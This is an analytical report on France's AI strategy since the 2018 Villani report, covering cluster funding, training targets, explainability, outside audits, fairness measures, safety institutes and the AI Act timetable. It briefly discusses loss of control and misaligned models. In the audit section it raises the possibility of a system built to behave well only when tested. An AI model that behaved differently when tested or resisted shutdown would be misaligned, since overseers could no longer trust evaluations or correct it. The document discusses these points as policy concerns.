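The ANR launched the call in June 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing co-chaired the jury of 16 experts that examined the full applications. The jury assessed the four existing institutes in a separate round and selected all of them, but asked two to revise the scale of their plans. Other universities submitted 16 letters of intent, followed by eight full applications, of which the jury selected five.

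Near the end of the process, the government cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million and the duration from seven years to five, according to the ANR's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster* (2024). The annual budget hardly changed, going from about €71 million to €72 million, but the universities lost two years of funding, and Villani had recommended a minimum of seven years.

Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024, as AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024) reported. The Prime Minister did not sign the decision until November, three years after the government first announced the programme. Temporary funding kept the old institutes going in the meantime. By 30 June 2025 the state had paid out €61 million. The court gives the following breakdown.

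| Cluster | Led by | Former 3IA | State grant (€m) | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Paris Sciences et Lettres | Yes | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Grenoble Alpes | Yes | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC | No | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne | No | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Lorraine and Strasbourg | No | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | No | 20 | 220% |
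| ANITI | Toulouse | Yes | 20 | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Côte d'Azur | Yes | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Rennes | No | 20 | 45% |

Companies had to contribute at least 20%, and most clusters secured much more. At Paris-Saclay and Côte d'Azur, companies pledged more than twice the state's grant. This suggests industry wanted what the institutes offered, as Villani had expected. The backers include Facebook's French subsidiary in Paris and Huawei in Grenoble, so some public laboratories now rely partly on the kind of company he wanted them to compete with.

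The newer clusters have also tried to bring disciplines together. At the Sorbonne, each of 21 research programmes has two leaders from different institutions, and DATAIA funds "synergy chairs" shared by three or four researchers, according to Science|Business' *France has committed €360 million to nine AI clusters*. Gérard Biau, who directs the Sorbonne's AI centre, saw the 2025 cuts to American research budgets as a chance to bring Europeans home and attract senior researchers from the United States.

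### Training 100,000 people a year

No state programme supported Villani's training target in the first phase, but the clusters now have their own target. They trained about 39,000 people in 2023 and aim to train just over 100,000 a year by 2030.

Most of the increase would be at bachelor's and master's level. The number of people trained at bachelor's level would almost quadruple, from 9,000 to 34,000, and the number at master's level would roughly double, from 21,000 to 45,000. Doctoral numbers would grow only from 2,200 to 3,600. This mix may suit employers, who need many people with a working knowledge of AI, but universities will also need far more teachers, most of whom come from doctoral programmes.

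The clusters' money mainly pays for temporary contracts, but the court points out that universities need permanent lecturers and professors to build lasting courses. The government set aside €40 million for chairs that a university could get only if it also created permanent posts, but it had committed none of this money by mid-2025 and postponed the scheme to the third phase. Universities can move posts from other subjects into AI, but this takes years and other departments lose those posts.

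In April 2026, the CNRS (2026) said it was helping to manage the clusters alongside the other national research bodies. The ANR had scheduled a first measurement of the clusters' results for that year.

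## Ethics as transparency, audit and public debate

Villani did not expect people to accept AI unless they could find out how it treated them. The ethics part of the report proposes ways to explain AI systems, test them from outside and debate in public what they should be allowed to do.

### Everyday algorithms and existential threats

Villani concentrated on algorithms already in use in credit, hiring, policing and news, mainly because they treated people unequally. Researchers had found, for example, that Google's targeted advertising tended to show women lower-paid jobs. He also feared that public distrust would hold AI back. He set aside AI's "existential threats" to humanity as "purely speculative", and he associated talk of the singularity, a point at which AI outgrows human control, with Silicon Valley companies whose vision of the future he did not want France to adopt.

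These are good reasons to work on everyday algorithms, but they do not justify leaving out the larger risk. A speculative danger can deserve research if the damage would be great enough, and company founders were not the only people worried. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction given as an example. The two problems also overlap because the opacity that worried Villani in credit scoring makes it hard to predict what a more powerful system will do.

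French officials were slow to change their minds about existential risk. Delegates at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 heard from the opening address onwards that it was science fiction, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city. There was little discussion of current harms either, so a preference for everyday problems does not explain the omission of safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* attributes it to Macron's wish to promote optimism and AI adoption.

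Yet on 31 January 2025, days before the summit, the government had opened INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years (LNE, 2025). In September 2026 Inria added a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, with a budget of €13.5 million (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA*, 2026), less than 4% of what the state is giving the IA Clusters.

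The official language was very different by 9 November 2026, when Macron presented the Paris Call, a declaration that covers the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The developers promised to build ways of shutting their models down, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

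France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence through safety instead, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). This costs less than competing over chips, but testers need access to the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access late and began examining leading American models in September, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

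The French public seems to worry about both kinds of risk at once. In a poll presented in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, 75% of respondents feared losing control of some AI systems, and respondents also worried about scams, deepfakes and biased algorithms.

### Explaining and justifying a decision

Villani's central argument is that society should not leave decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice and health to systems that nobody can explain, because such decisions must be justifiable and nobody can justify a decision they cannot explain.

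Few people would dispute the second premise, but the first depends on what "explain" means. In a traditional program, a programmer writes the rules, so a bank can point to the rule it applied, such as a minimum income. A deep neural network learns up to millions of numerical settings from examples, and nobody can follow a single case through all of them. This makes it a black box, meaning people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot readily tell why.

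The report says that older methods, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), have the same problem. It attributes the problem to the lack of a readable account of which features of a case mattered most. Producing that account is much easier than tracing the whole calculation.

People can justify a general practice with even less explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it worked. But a person refused a loan needs more than evidence that the system is usually right, because the refusal may be a mistake and is hard to challenge without knowing the reasons for it. The first premise is therefore convincing for individual decisions, as long as "explain" means giving the main reasons.

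The EU's Court of Justice took roughly this view in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a mathematical formula would not.

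Explaining a decision does not make it right. A bank that tells an applicant "you would have got the loan at another address" has explained its decision and probably given the applicant grounds to contest it.

Villani thought the models that were easiest to explain usually performed worse. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often do just as well on structured records such as credit histories. Where that is true, a lender has little excuse for using a black-box model. For images and language, no simple model performs comparably to the complex ones.

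The Villani report suggested that research might make the workings of these systems understandable. It urged France to follow the example of Explainable AI, a programme that DARPA launched in 2016. DARPA funded 13 projects on more understandable models, clearer interfaces and the psychology of a satisfactory explanation.

Ten years later, researchers still cannot fully explain a large neural network. They can identify some of the concepts that a language model represents internally and trace parts of how it produces an answer. These partial explanations may help engineers catch bad behaviour but may not give a rejected applicant reasons they could use in court.

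### Testing a system from outside

Villani did not want regulation to wait for this research. He proposed that auditors test a system with false data or invented users and compare the results, often without reading its code. In one of his examples, an auditor sends a recruitment site many CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compares the interviews and salaries they are offered.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the candidate's sex. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

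| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---:|
| Both get an interview | 220 |
| Only the man does | 80 |
| Only the woman does | 20 |
| Neither does | 680 |

The site invites 300 men and 240 women, or 30% against 24%. The 100 pairs in which the results differ are the most informative. If sex made no difference, about 50 of them should favour the man, with a standard deviation of 5. Instead, 80 do, which is six standard deviations above 50, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor has strong evidence of discrimination without knowing how the site works.

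But the same test could miss a different kind of discrimination. Suppose the site rejects everyone with a long career break, and that 30% of women and 10% of men in the real applicant pool have had one. Matched pairs would show no gap, although the rule excludes three times as large a share of women. French law can treat this as discrimination unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the rule is a necessary and appropriate way to achieve it. Villani asked for CVs that represented the site's real users, which would help. The auditor would still have to compare groups as well as matched pairs.

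A company might also design a system to behave well only when someone tests it, as Volkswagen did with the emissions of its diesel cars. An outside test also would not show why the site rejected a particular woman, so audits are better at detecting that a system is unfair overall than at explaining one decision.

Observing a program from outside often doesn't provide enough evidence to prove a case in court. Villani therefore wanted a body of certified experts who could also examine a company's documents, databases and code. Independent regulators and the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman who handles discrimination complaints, could call on these experts during investigations. A company might have to open a technical interface so that auditors could test its program with huge numbers of artificial users. PEReN, set up in 2020, does some of this technical work, but it assists public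 authorities and does not certify evidence for the courts.

He also wanted charities and journalists to carry out audits, with public support for obtaining data, storing it securely and reverse-engineering systems. Citizens could help by donating their data. The EU's Digital Services Act now partly provides for this kind of scrutiny. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms.

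### Who decides what is fair

Villani's model for such work was the American news organisation ProPublica. In 2016 it investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

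Both can be true, as another invented example with two groups of 100 people shows. In group A, 50 people reoffend, and the software flags 50, 30 of them correctly. In group B, 20 people reoffend, and the software flags 20, 12 of them correctly. In each group, 60% of the flags are correct, and the software flags 60% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who did not reoffend (40%) and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%).

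The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this conflict is unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates, unless predictions are perfect. An auditor can measure both kinds of fairness, but someone else has to decide which matters more. This problem is a strong argument for the public debate Villani wanted, but the report does not discuss it.

Villani proposed an independent national ethics committee to lead public debate on AI ethics, modelled on the one France created for health and life sciences in 1983. The president, ministers, universities and the heads of the two houses of parliament could ask for its opinion, and it could also choose its own subjects. It would include members of the public and hold consultations.

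France set up a pilot digital ethics committee under the health committee in December 2019 and made it permanent in 2024. The pilot published opinions on subjects such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and generative AI. Its role was advisory, as Villani had intended, so its opinions did not bind companies or ministers.

Villani had only encouraged existing international efforts, including Quebec's proposal for a world agency based in Montreal. France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 with 13 other founding members, and opened expert centres in Montreal and Paris. The partnership produced research and advice, and became part of the OECD's work on AI in 2024. The Cour des comptes gives France some credit for getting international bodies to take up AI governance, but that credit goes more to French diplomacy in general than to the 2018 report.

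### Duties, training and collective rights

EU data protection law requires organisations to assess privacy risks before they process data in certain sensitive ways. They do the assessment themselves, correct any problems and must be able to show an inspector what they did. Villani wanted developers to do a similar discrimination impact assessment, using free software like the tool the CNIL had made for privacy. Self-assessment is quicker than asking permission, but it lets a company judge its own work, so the proposal depends on the audits.

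The closest equivalent to Villani's proposal is in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk. The Act requires certain users of AI, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, to assess its effects on fundamental rights, whereas Villani's proposal was aimed at developers. In 2026 the EU also widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Such data is useful because an auditor cannot easily check whether a system disadvantages a group without knowing who belongs to it.

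Villani wanted ethics taught in every engineering and computer science course to help with problems the law does not cover, such as whether a programmer should try to expose users to a wider range of views. He also suggested that students could combine a major in computing with a minor in law, or the reverse. In 2025 the Cour des comptes found that France was still behind in adapting its courses to AI in general.

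Villani argued for collective rights because data protection law covers only information about identifiable people, while statistics about a neighbourhood can also cause harm, for instance if they lead to more police patrols there. His practical proposal was to let consumer associations, which could already sue to stop misuse of personal data, seek compensation for victims too. Parliament allowed this in June 2018, in a bill it had been examining since before the report appeared. The change helped individuals whose data a company had misused, but gave neighbourhoods no rights over statistics about them.

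The report recommended that it always be possible to hold a human accountable for damage, whether the person who made the decision or the creator of the algorithm. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The EU did adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

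### Police and weapons

Villani separated two kinds of predictive policing: identifying places where crime is likely, and identifying people likely to commit it or fall victim to it. He worried that judges and officers would follow the software because it was easier than defending a different decision. He wanted citizens to know their rights to an explanation and an effective remedy, and asked whether some decisions should stay entirely with humans. The AI Act has since banned predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest only on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover mapping crime hotspots.

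Villani supported the French position that a human must remain ultimately responsible for the use of lethal force. He suggested a scale of autonomy that would keep torpedoes, anti-missile defences and remotely operated systems out of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons. Excluding these systems would make agreement easier, but it could leave a treaty with little to forbid. He wanted France to help write the rules without first giving up advanced capabilities.

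Villani also proposed an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons. Export controls work best on military equipment, but the AI required for these weapons comes mostly from civilian companies, and anyone with some training could adapt it.

The armed forces ministry created its own ethics committee in January 2020. In 2021 it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. The AI Act does not apply to military systems, so international rules matter more for them. France had started the UN discussions on autonomous weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts first met at the end of 2017, but the difficulty of defining such weapons complicated the talks.

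### The AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act covers many of the areas that worried Villani, including hiring, credit, education and public services. This does not show that he influenced it, since many governments and researchers had the same concerns. France also argued for lighter regulation in November 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in asking that developers of the most general models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

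The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its most demanding rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems. As of December 2026 the main dates are these:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including crime prediction based only on profiling |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers for national market surveillance authorities |
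| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two dates for the high-risk rules, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes the new bans. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU only gained time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

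If the dates hold, the high-risk rules for recruitment software will apply almost ten years after Villani proposed testing such software with matched CVs.
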